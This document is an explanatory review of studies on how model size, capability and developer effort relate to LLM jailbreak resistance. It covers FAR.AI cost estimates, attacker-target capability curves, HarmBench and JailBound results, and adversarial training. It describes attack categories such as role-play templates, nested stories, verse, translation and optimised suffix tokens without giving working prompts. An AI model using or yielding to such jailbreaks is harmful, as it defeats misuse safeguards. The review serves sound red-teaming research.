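Capability explains little of the difference in how well models resist jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the rest depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into building, testing and deploying defences. Its main evidence comes from its own expert attackers, who try to find a jailbreak that works across many requests about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes and an already public attack to break one model, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break another released six months later.

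A newer model may be both more capable and better defended, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, gave a better comparison in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. The model's size and capability were the same in both cases, so the gap is probably due to the developer having worked much harder to prevent biological misuse.

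In the same talk, Davies showed the GPQA plot and said that more capable models "tend to be a bit better". He called GPQA a flawed measure of capability and thought the trend was tiny compared with the fortyfold difference in attack time.

Later tests also found very large gaps in jailbreak resistance between leading models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a combination that works on more than three quarters of the requests in a dangerous field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. All four are leading models, so capability is unlikely to explain a gap of more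 than two hundredfold.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found a comparable gap. Adversarial prompts succeeded 2% of the time on Anthropic's model and 62% of the time on Google's Gemini, and a newer version of Gemini did no better.

The institute's explanation fits all of this, but it is an inference. None of these studies measured effort, because developers don't publish what they spend on safety training. Effort may also depend on capability. The institute notes that companies choose which systems get their most advanced safeguards. If they tend to choose their most capable ones, some of the small advantage for capable models is due to the safeguards. Many of these safeguards are also filters separate from the model.

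### When the attacker is also a model

The strongest evidence that capable models are harder to jailbreak comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. The 29 targets ranged from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model, to OpenAI's o3. The attackers were open models that the researchers had first retrained not to refuse to attack.

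Each attacker used four methods on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. Three methods put the whole attack in one message, and the fourth spread it over a conversation. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each request and succeeded if any of them worked. These are optimised attacks, because the attacker could read the target's replies and revise its approach.

Panfilov and colleagues recorded the highest ASR that any attacker achieved against each target. This maximum fell as the target's score rose on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It fell gradually until the target's score matched the best attacker's, about 62%, and steeply after that. The fitted curve had an R² of 0.83, compared with the institute's 0.097.

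They then modelled ASR using the gap in capability between attacker and target. Test scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so they first converted them with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near the two ends. The gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the predicted success rate is

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. ASR is close to 100% when the attacker is far more capable than the target and close to zero when it is far less capable. The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b moves it sideways. A better-defended target has a lower b, so the attacker needs a larger capability lead to reach the same ASR.

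For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. Panfilov and colleagues used these values to forecast how a human attacker would fare, assuming that the human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and never improve. The formula gives:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the attacker) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

On this forecast, a fixed attacker gradually loses the ability to jailbreak new models. The same formula implies that an existing model becomes easier to jailbreak over time, because attackers can use newer, more capable models against it.

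I would not read much into the exact percentages. An exam score is a crude measure of a person's talent for jailbreaking, and people learn new tricks and share them, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. Each target's curve also comes from varying the attacker while the target stays the same. The forecast instead holds the attacker fixed and varies the target, so it assumes that a stronger target has the same effect as a weaker attacker. This assumption has some support, since the curve from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models came close to predicting the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models.

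The R² of 0.83 also excludes four outliers, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. All four were much harder to jailbreak than their modest test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models' safety training was the reason, and note that Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests too. These are examples of weaker models that resist jailbreaks better than stronger ones, but heavy safety training explains their resistance more easily than small size does.

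Even so, the difference between 0.83 and 0.097 is too large for four models to explain. The range of targets probably matters a lot. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from a billion parameters to some of the most capable available, whereas the competitions used only leading models of their day. A trend that is obvious over a wide range can disappear among models with similar scores, just as height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professionals. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety instructions, which would have removed some of the differences between developers.

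Their result is compatible with Phare's finding on encoding, because the attackers mostly used persuasion, role-play and similar tactics in ordinary language, which even a weak target can follow. But the steep fall in the table may not apply to simple jailbreaks, which don't change after a refusal.

### How pooling can hide the effect of size

Phare and the competitions pool models from many developers, and this can give a misleading answer about size. Take two invented providers, each with a smaller and a larger model:

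| Provider | Parameters | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5B | 10% |
| A | 20B | 5% |
| B | 70B | 60% |
| B | 400B | 50% |

Within each provider, the larger model is safer. When the providers are pooled, the trend reverses: the two smallest models have an average ASR of 7.5% and the two largest an average of 55%, and the correlation between ASR and the logarithm of size is +0.78. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because provider B is bad at safety training and sells bigger models.

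Pooling can also hide a real effect. If provider B's models had ASRs of 12% and 8% instead, the larger model would still be safer in both pairs, but the pooled correlation would be almost zero. A report of "no meaningful correlation" is therefore consistent with larger models being safer within every family, and also with their being less safe within every family if the developers with the largest models are also the most careful.

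The usual remedy is to give each provider its own baseline:

ASR = provider's baseline + β × log₁₀(size).

β is the change in ASR for a tenfold increase in model size within a provider's range. For the four models in the table, β is about −11 percentage points, but without the baselines it is +27 points.

Something similar may be happening in the 2026 competition. The correlation across all 13 models was weak, but within the Claude family ASR fell as price rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, but say capability might help within a family. They also mention Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which was more capable and harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier. That pair is better evidence that capability helps than that size does, since "Lite" names a cheaper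 tier.

The order of the Claude models in the competition is surprising because Haiku 4.5 resisted poetry attacks far better than Sonnet 4.5. The gap between them in the competition was small, and competitors chose what to send to each model. Haiku also ran with step-by-step reasoning and Sonnet ran without it, which may have helped Haiku. Still, Haiku's clear advantage against poems did not extend to hidden instructions, so the effect of size seems to depend on the attack, even for one pair of models.

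## Open-weight families tested size by size

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download. They are better than commercial product lines for studying the effect of size, because their developers usually publish the parameter counts and a tester can send every size the same prompts with no hidden filter in between.

Studies disagree about how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with model size within a family. Some found that it stays flat as models grow, while others found that it falls steeply, rises, or peaks at a middle size. In most of these results, fixed disguises for harmful requests work better on models with several billion parameters than on tiny or very large ones. But one 2026 study found that ASR also fell as small models grew, and the best-known older study found no drop among the largest models.

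### No trend between 7B and 70B

HarmBench (2024) is the standard source on whether larger models resist attacks better. Mazeika and colleagues compared sizes within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using four attack methods. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, although earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. Robustness differed greatly between families, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

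Model size made little difference to how often one optimised attack succeeded against Llama 2, an early open-weight family from Meta. The attack's success rate was 31.8% against the 7B model and 30.2% against the 13B. Mazeika and colleagues then trained a different 7B model to withstand that attack, and the attack's success rate against it was 5.9%.

Any test like this needs a rule for scoring incompetent answers. If a model agrees to write malware but the code doesn't run, HarmBench's judge counts the attack as a success because the model clearly tried. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to keep a model's ability separate from its willingness, since otherwise a small model that agreed to everything and did it badly would look safe.

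Mazeika and colleagues made one exception, for the 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For these, the judge checks whether the reply contains the text by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of a passage. The ASR on these requests did rise at the largest sizes, and they suspect that the smaller models couldn't produce the text. So a judge that counts only correct answers as successful attacks can make small models look safer even if they refuse no more often than large ones.

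HarmBench's size comparison included no models under 7 billion parameters, so it can't show how the much smaller ones that run on phones behave. All its models also date from early 2024 or before, when developers had less practice at safety training.

### A steep fall with fixed templates

Pal (2026) got a very different result in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*. Pal, an independent researcher who did the work at a hackathon, tested twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates, which are ready-made wrappers such as a role-play or a persuasive pretext. Pal didn't adapt the templates to any model, so these are simple jailbreaks.

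In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the attack success rate (ASR) with templates fell from 70.8% at 0.5B to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. In Meta's Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 53.8% at 3B and 17.4% at 70B. The table lists the ten models with public sizes, and all its figures are percentages except the log-odds shift.

| Model | Plain ASR | ASR in templates | Log-odds shift | Incoherent replies | Template ASR minus incoherent replies |
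|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 2.90 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 2.39 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 2.06 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 2.30 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 2.28 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.79 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 2.23 | 21.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8 | 25.4 | 1.91 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
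| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0 | 41.0 | 2.39 | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8 | 12.0 | 2.01 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

At first sight the templates work far better on small models. They added 59 percentage points to the ASR of the smallest Qwen2.5 model and only 11 points to that of the largest. But the smallest model also started from a higher plain ASR, and a gap in points depends heavily on the starting level. Pal therefore compares odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The log-odds shift is

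s = logit(ASR in templates) − logit(plain ASR), where the logit, as before, is the logarithm of the odds.

For Qwen2.5 72B, the odds of a harmful answer to a plain request are 0.018 / 0.982 = 0.0183. In a template they are 0.126 / 0.874 = 0.144. The template multiplies the odds by 7.9, so s = ln 7.9 ≈ 2.06. For the 0.5B model the same calculation gives a factor of 18.1, the highest of the twelve, and the lowest is 5.7.

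On this scale, the effect of the templates varies much less with model size. The average shift was 2.3 for the small models and 2.0 for the large ones, and Pal calculates that a small error rate in the judge could account for nearly all of that difference. So the templates seem to weaken refusals about equally at every size. The large models end up safer mainly because they were already better at refusing plain requests.

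Poems had a different effect in the study by Bisconti and colleagues. By the same calculation, verse roughly doubled the odds of a harmful answer from GPT-5 nano but multiplied those of the full GPT-5 by almost six. Even in Llama 4, where the larger model stayed safer overall, verse multiplied the larger model's odds by about 14 and the smaller model's by about 8. A larger model's safety advantage on plain requests may therefore shrink under some kinds of rewording but not others.

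#### The two exceptions

Two of the models Pal tested don't fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had less than half the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 3B. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, did far worse than the 70B-class models.

Mixtral's ASR of 41.0% looks less odd if the model is measured by its 13 billion active parameters, since both its size and its ASR then fall between those of the 7B and 70B models. Its age could explain the result equally well, because it is the oldest model in the test. The mixture-of-experts design alone is unlikely to be the cause, because DeepSeek-V3 also uses this kind of design and has one of the lowest ASRs.

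Phi-3.5-mini's result is harder to explain by any measure of size. The model may have had better safety training. It was also the only locally run model known to use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, while the Qwen and Llama models picked tokens partly at random.

#### How much of the fall is real

Small models often gave incoherent replies. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 31.1% of replies were incoherent and the attack success rate (ASR) was 70.8%. These add up to more than 100%, so the judge must have counted some incoherent replies as harmful answers.

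As a worst-case check, Pal subtracted all the incoherent replies from the ASR, as if the judge had wrongly marked every one as a success. Small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still had a higher average ASR than large ones, at about 40% compared with about 16%. Phi-3.5-mini still did better than other models of its size, but its score was now level with that of Llama 3.1 70B.

Among the small models, though, the trend almost disappeared. Qwen2.5 had 39.7% at 0.5B and 38.9% at 7B. Llama had 40.9% at 1B and 36.4% at 3B, a difference too small to mean much with 400 prompts. The true figures probably lie between the raw and the adjusted ones. Pal's evidence is therefore much stronger for a fall between 7B and 70B than for a fall below 7B.

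But Pal also ran the models differently, with those below 8B on a single free graphics chip, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and the larger ones through hosting companies, which may add their own filters. Pal writes that running one model both ways would be the decisive check, and that the study does not include this test.

A side experiment in the same paper nearly provides that check. To test whether a user's location matters, Pal took prompts from one of the template collections and sent them from five cities to a hosted copy of Qwen2.5 7B. The ASR was between 45% and 51%, compared with 51.2% for the local copy. The prompts weren't identical to those in the main test, but the hosted 7B model's ASR was far above the hosted 72B model's 12.6%, so hosting probably doesn't explain the gap.

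Factors other than size may also have affected the results. The Llama comparison mixes two generations, 3.2 for the small models and 3.1 for the large one, though the Qwen2.5 models are all from one generation and their ASR fell just as steeply. The larger models may also have had better safety training, and each hosting company used its own settings for how randomly a model chose its words.

#### A look inside two models

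Pal also looked for a cause inside the network. When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Pal recorded these activations in Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5 0.5B at the last token of 120 paired examples of refusal and compliance. Pal then reduced each list to two numbers and measured how well a straight line could separate the two groups.

The measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. For plain requests, d was 6.78 in Phi-3.5-mini and 1.58 in the Qwen model. When the requests were placed inside the templates, d fell to 3.97 and 0.36, respectively. If both groups followed bell curves, these values would mean an overlap of about 5% in Phi-3.5-mini and about 86% in the Qwen model, where refusing and complying had become nearly indistinguishable by this measure.

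This fits the idea that a template makes a weak model less able to distinguish which requests to refuse, but it provides little evidence about size. Pal tested only two models, which come from different developers, and one is the exception to the size trend. Comparing Phi-3.5-mini with Llama 3.2 3B, which is about as large but much easier to jailbreak, would separate the effect of size from that of training.

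### Below 5B, larger models often do worse against disguises

Two surveys of small models look closely at the size range where Pal's evidence is weakest. The larger, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), tested 59 models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions. It used HarmBench's judge, greedy decoding and twelve kinds of test, from plain requests to optimised attacks.

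Model size barely correlated with the average attack success rate (+0.11, where +1 would mean that a larger model always did worse). On two optimised attacks built around long, human-written templates, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to do worse. Wang and colleagues think the larger models follow complicated instructions better, which makes those attacks more likely to work.

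Their correlations pool many families, so it is more informative to look inside one. The survey includes a test with a fixed set of human-written templates, which is a simple jailbreak, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models show how its results can differ from those for plain requests:

| ASR (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 35.7 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Fixed templates | 17.4 | 36.0 | 26.6 | 21.1 |

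With plain requests, each larger model does at least slightly better than the one before. With templates, the smallest model does best, the 1.7B model does worst, and the ASR falls again above that size. Adding a template halved the smallest model's ASR. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR also fell when Bisconti and colleagues put their requests in verse.

The fixed templates also worked better on larger models in several other families. The ASR rose from 7.4% on Llama 3.2 1B to 16.9% on Llama 3.2 3B. In Google's Gemma 3 it rose from 5.1% at 270 million parameters to 41.4% at one billion, and in the SmolLM family from 40.6% at 135 million to 71.7% at 1.7 billion. The ASR barely changed with size in a few others, such as H2O-Danube3.

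The StableLM models span a wider range of sizes. The 12B model answered 18.6% of the plain requests, while two 1.6B versions answered 61.4% and 75.7%. With the fixed templates, the 12B model's ASR was 53.1%, close to the smaller models' 51.7% and 59.1%. Testing only plain requests would have greatly overstated how much the extra size helped.

Training made a bigger difference than size in this survey. Two versions of TinyLlama, both with 1.1 billion parameters, had average attack success rates of 25.7% and 58.8%. The rate for a 2B MiniCPM model rose from 41.7% to 60.5% after its developer trained it further on human preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that this further training rewarded helpfulness without enough examples of refusal.

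The other survey, *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 small models and three larger ones. It reports that security tends to get worse as models get smaller, especially under jailbreaks, and Pal cites it for this. But its detailed results show the opposite within the two families where this is easiest to check. Averaged over five attacks, the ASR rose from 34.3% at 0.5B to 41.9% at 1.5B and 50.4% at 3B for Qwen2.5, and from 7.4% at 1B to 23.5% at 3B for Llama 3.2.

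The text and the results differ so much because Yi and colleagues pooled all their models, and the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters happened to do fairly well. Across all 16 models, the correlation between size and jailbreak ASR is only about −0.13. This is a small real-life case of Simpson's paradox, since ASR falls slightly with size overall but rises with size within both families.

Two of their five attacks were optimised, but leaving those out doesn't change the direction of the result. The other three attacks put the request in a nested story, spelled out a key word as a picture made of text characters, or translated the request into less common languages. The average success rate of these three attacks rose from 17.8% at 0.5B to 34.3% at 3B in Qwen2.5, and from 10.0% on the smaller Llama model to 13.8% on the larger one. Nearly all the increase in Qwen2.5 came from the nested story.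 The character pictures worked best on the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and worst on the 3B one.

On plain requests, Qwen2.5's ASR again fell with size, from 7.9% at 0.5B to 0.8% at 3B. So at least in Qwen, a larger model can be more likely to refuse a plain harmful request but more likely to answer the same request when it is disguised. Both surveys found that some of the weakest models gave meaningless replies to complicated disguises. The judge scored these replies as safe, so some of the small models' apparent resistance comes from failing to understand the prompt.

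### Distilled models that got worse with size

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained several smaller open-weight models on the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1. Researchers at Queen's University and the University of Waterloo tested five of these distilled models on HarmBench. Their paper, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports that attack success generally rose with model size.

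The most striking figures are for an optimised attack, whose ASR went from 33.4% at 1.5B to 55.3% at 32B. The path between them was uneven, with 44.7% at 8B and 35.9% at 14B. The simpler tests changed less:

| ASR (%) | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 34.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| Fixed human-written templates | 30.7 | 39.1 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Optimised attack | 33.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 55.3 |

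For the fixed templates, almost all of the rise came between 1.5B and 7B, and the line is flat after that. The templates added almost nothing to the plain ASR, probably because these models refused so little without them.

This seems to be because DeepSeek's distillation passed on the ability to work through a request without much of the judgement about which requests to refuse. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 1.5B model had an average ASR of 28.9%. Two other models of the same size, also distilled from R1, had ASRs of 6.7% and 1.6%. Their developers had included examples of reasoning about safety in the distillation data.

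The distilled models also come from different base families. Yi and colleagues describe an 8B model distilled from R1 that started from Llama, while Wang and colleagues list the 1.5B and 7B models as starting from Qwen. The paper also prints the same column of results for two different attacks, so at least one of the columns is wrong. The general direction is plausible, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

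### A peak in the middle

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more sizes per family than any other study here and found that attack success often peaks at a middle size. It covered 46 models, using greedy decoding and 169 prompts in most settings.

A language model wrote the prompts, using disguises such as persuasion, fictional scenarios and encoding. The researchers first sent these prompts to each target unchanged, which makes that stage a test of simple jailbreaks. They then used each target's weights to optimise the prompts against it. The table shows the results of both stages.

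| Family | Sizes | ASR before optimisation (%) | ASR after optimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 11B | 12.4, 15.6, 21.4, 23.8 | 31.4, 44.6, 61.2, 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 14.2, 5.8, 18.2, 18.8, 16.4, 9.5 | 38.4, 19.8, 51.2, 57.8, 71.6, 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 10.4, 19.2, 35.4, 15.8 | 28.2, 52.4, 71.6, 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 6.4, 16.8, 22.4, 12.2 | 24.4, 46.0, 65.4, 37.4 |
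| Vicuna | 7B, 13B, 33B | 39.6, 41.2, 42.8 | 54.0, 58.4, 63.0 |

After optimisation, the peak is at 14B for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma 3. (The table omits the paper's 9B Gemma 3 model because 9B isn't one of the usual Gemma 3 sizes.) The Llama results rise up to 11B, the largest size tested, so we can't tell whether they would fall at larger sizes.

The figures before optimisation matter more for simple jailbreaks. With 169 prompts, the standard error of a gap between two models is around 4 percentage points. The Qwen3.5 peak is much too large to be chance, because the 9B model's ASR is 25 points above the 0.8B model's and almost 20 above the 27B model's. In Gemma 3, the rise from 1B to 12B is about as convincing, and the fall after 12B is about two and a half standard errors. Qwen2.5 has more of a plateau between 3B and 14B than a peak.

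As an explanation, *JailBound* suggests that larger models may get better both at following a complicated prompt and at working out its malicious intent. Its experiments don't test this, and the paper warns against reading any of the peaks as a threshold that applies to other models. That warning seems right, because the worst size for Qwen3.5 was 9B, while the worst size for Qwen3 in the survey by Wang and colleagues was 1.7B.

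### What could explain the disagreement

Several studies tested the same small models with fixed disguises, so their results can be put side by side. All figures are ASRs in per cent. The column for Yi and colleagues shows the average of their three fixed attacks, and the *JailBound* column shows the ASR before optimisation. A dash means the study didn't test the model.

| Model | Pal | Wang and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | *JailBound* |
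|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.6 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.8 | 14.9 | 17.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | – | 31.1 | 34.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2 | – | – | 18.8 |

For the smallest models, Pal's figures are several times higher than the others. Only Pal's figures fall as models get larger. The figures in all the other columns rise, though some of the increases could be due to chance.

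#### Decoding

One possible reason is that Pal had the small Llama and Qwen models choose their words partly at random, while the other three studies used greedy decoding. Pal ran Phi-3.5-mini with greedy decoding and got an ASR of 25.4%, close to the 28.0% that Wang and colleagues measured with their own templates, which hints that the decoding method matters.

One model is limited evidence, though. On plain requests, the two studies roughly agree about the other small models despite using different decoding. Llama 3.2 1B had an ASR of 16.0% in Pal's test and 21.4% in the other. Random sampling would therefore have to matter a lot inside templates and very little outside them. That is possible if a template leaves a small model close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, as Pal's analysis of the Qwen model's internals suggests.

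Pal's templates may also be better. The judge may have scored confused replies too generously, but that can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B still has an ASR of 40.9% after Pal's stress test.

Compression is an unlikely cause. Yi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B with compressed versions of itself and found the compressed versions about as safe or slightly safer. Wang and colleagues also found that safety improved slightly across the Qwen2.5 models they compressed.

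#### The range of sizes

Below about 3B parameters, three of the four studies in the table suggest that fixed disguises work better as models grow. Above 7B, Pal found a large fall in their success with size in Qwen2.5, and *JailBound* found falls in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. Differences in the sizes tested can therefore explain why a survey of tiny models and a test of 70B models disagree.

Differences in the size ranges tested can't explain why Pal and HarmBench disagree, although Pal lists this as one possible reason. Qwen2.5's attack success rate fell by almost 39 points between 7B and 72B, essentially the range HarmBench covered.

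The age of the models may be a better explanation. In *JailBound*, the attack success rate does not fall between 7B and 33B for Vicuna, a family from 2023, which is consistent with HarmBench. It does fall with size in newer families. Developers may have become better at using a large model's abilities to teach it what to refuse. But 01.AI's models, from about the same period as Vicuna, are a counterexample, since their rate fell from 33.8% at 6B to 18.5% at 34B on the same unoptimised prompts.

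#### Fixed and optimised attacks

The type of attack changes the ASR more reliably than it changes how ASR varies with model size. In *JailBound*, optimising the attack roughly doubled or tripled most ASRs, but the peak stayed at the same model size in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. In DeepSeek's distilled models, however, ASR jumped at 32B under the optimised attack but not under the fixed templates.

A strong enough attack can also make the attack success rate useless for comparing sizes, because every model fails. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports an optimised attack that eventually broke all 40 target models, although larger ones generally took more rounds.

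#### Mixed generations

Pal and *JailBound* both compare Llama models from versions 3.1 and 3.2. The attack success rate fell with size in Pal's comparison but rose in *JailBound*'s. Mixing generations can't explain both results on its own, and Pal also found that the rate fell with size in Qwen2.5, a single generation of models.

For recent open-weight models, the evidence for a fall at the top of the size range is fairly good. The evidence for a rise at the bottom is also decent, but the disagreement with Pal is too large to ignore. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. Researchers could test whether decoding explains the disagreement by running Pal's templates on all seven, once with greedy decoding and once with random word choice.

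## Experiments that vary size in training

Some researchers train models of several sizes themselves, using the same method for each. They therefore don't have to assume that a developer trained the small and large models in a family the same way, and any difference in the results is more likely to come from size.

In these experiments, size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. Larger models tended to learn more from each training example, so they often needed less safety data for the same level of protection. They also tended to pick up harmful behaviour faster from contaminated data. Most of the attacks were optimised, so the results are only indirect evidence about simple jailbreaks.

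### Human attackers against three sizes of model

An early experiment of this kind came from Anthropic, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took language models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and made four kinds of assistant from each:

- The plain model saw one example conversation before the user's message and had no safety measures.
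- The prompted model saw 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) picked out the least harmful ones.
- The RLHF model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the preference model's scores.

Ganguli and colleagues then paid 324 US crowdworkers to talk to these assistants and try to make them say harmful things. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. They made 38,961 attempts, mostly conversations of one to four turns. The workers could react to each reply, so these attempts were not simple jailbreaks.

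The preference model scored how harmless each assistant's worst reply was. By this measure, larger RLHF models were clearly harder to attack, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, but those ratings showed no clear trend for any kind of model.

This disagreement weakens the result, because the RLHF models were trained to do well on the same kind of score later used to measure their improvement. A larger model might have become better at satisfying the preference model without becoming much harder for people to attack. But the human ratings were noisy, and noise can hide a real trend. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, rising to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

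Ganguli and colleagues paired each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size, so the 52B assistant was larger than the 2.7B one and was also trained with a larger preference model.

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, although at 52B the RLHF model matched the rejection-sampling model's harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models often resisted attacks by being evasive. In informal tests outside the main data, they also found that role-play could get harmful replies from an RLHF model, but they did not compare how models of different sizes responded to it.

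### Size without safety training

Three sizes are too few to establish much of a trend. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range. It used the Pythia family, ten research models of different sizes all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B.

They turned these models into classifiers, which output one of two labels instead of writing text. The conversion removes some parameters, leaving the Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion. The six tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and identifying the longer of two words.

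The main attack used the model's weights to search for ten tokens that would flip the model's answer when added to the end of the text. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of texts the model had classified correctly before the attack but got wrong after it. Leaving out texts the model had already got wrong kept the measure of robustness separate from the model's basic ability.

Larger models resisted the attack better on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and on word length, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

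Howe and colleagues also ran one test in which the models wrote replies. They attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, and the attack success rate fell steadily as model size increased. They suspect this was because Alibaba had given the chat models safety training and the larger ones had learned more from it.

*JailBound* found almost the opposite in the same family, where its optimised attack worked almost twice as often at 14B as at 0.5B. The type of attack may explain the difference. Many of *JailBound*'s disguises required the model to follow a story or an argument, which a string of meaningless tokens does not. A small model could therefore be vulnerable to the tokens but fail to understand the disguises. Howe and colleagues also counted only requests that the model had refused in plain form, which excludes many that a small model would have answered anyway.

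### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to withstand the attack. Each round of this adversarial training had four steps:

1. Attack 200 texts, using the current version of the model to find the most effective tokens.
2. Add the attacked texts to a growing pool.
3. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from ordinary texts.
4. Train the model to give the correct label for all of them, then start the next round.

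The attack became stronger each round, so the model was repeatedly trained on new examples of its own mistakes. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every size, and the models' accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given ASR. But they needed more computation in total, because each example costs more to process in a larger model. A common estimate of training compute is

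C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model ten times larger therefore needs about ten times as much computation per token. To break even, it would have to learn the same lesson from a tenth of the examples. The larger models saved examples, but not that many.

Larger models may need fewer rounds of training partly because they start closer to the target, which would let them reach it sooner even if they learned no faster. Howe and colleagues report that when a larger model began with an advantage, it kept that advantage during training but did not increase it.

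The larger models generalised better to a slightly different attack. After training against tokens at the end of an email, the larger Pythia models also resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through it, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. If safety training on chat models works similarly, a larger model may cope better with a small variation on a familiar jailbreak, but its size may not help much with a very different one.

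#### Who gains when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also examined how much computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% attack success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of this relationship shows whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more computation.

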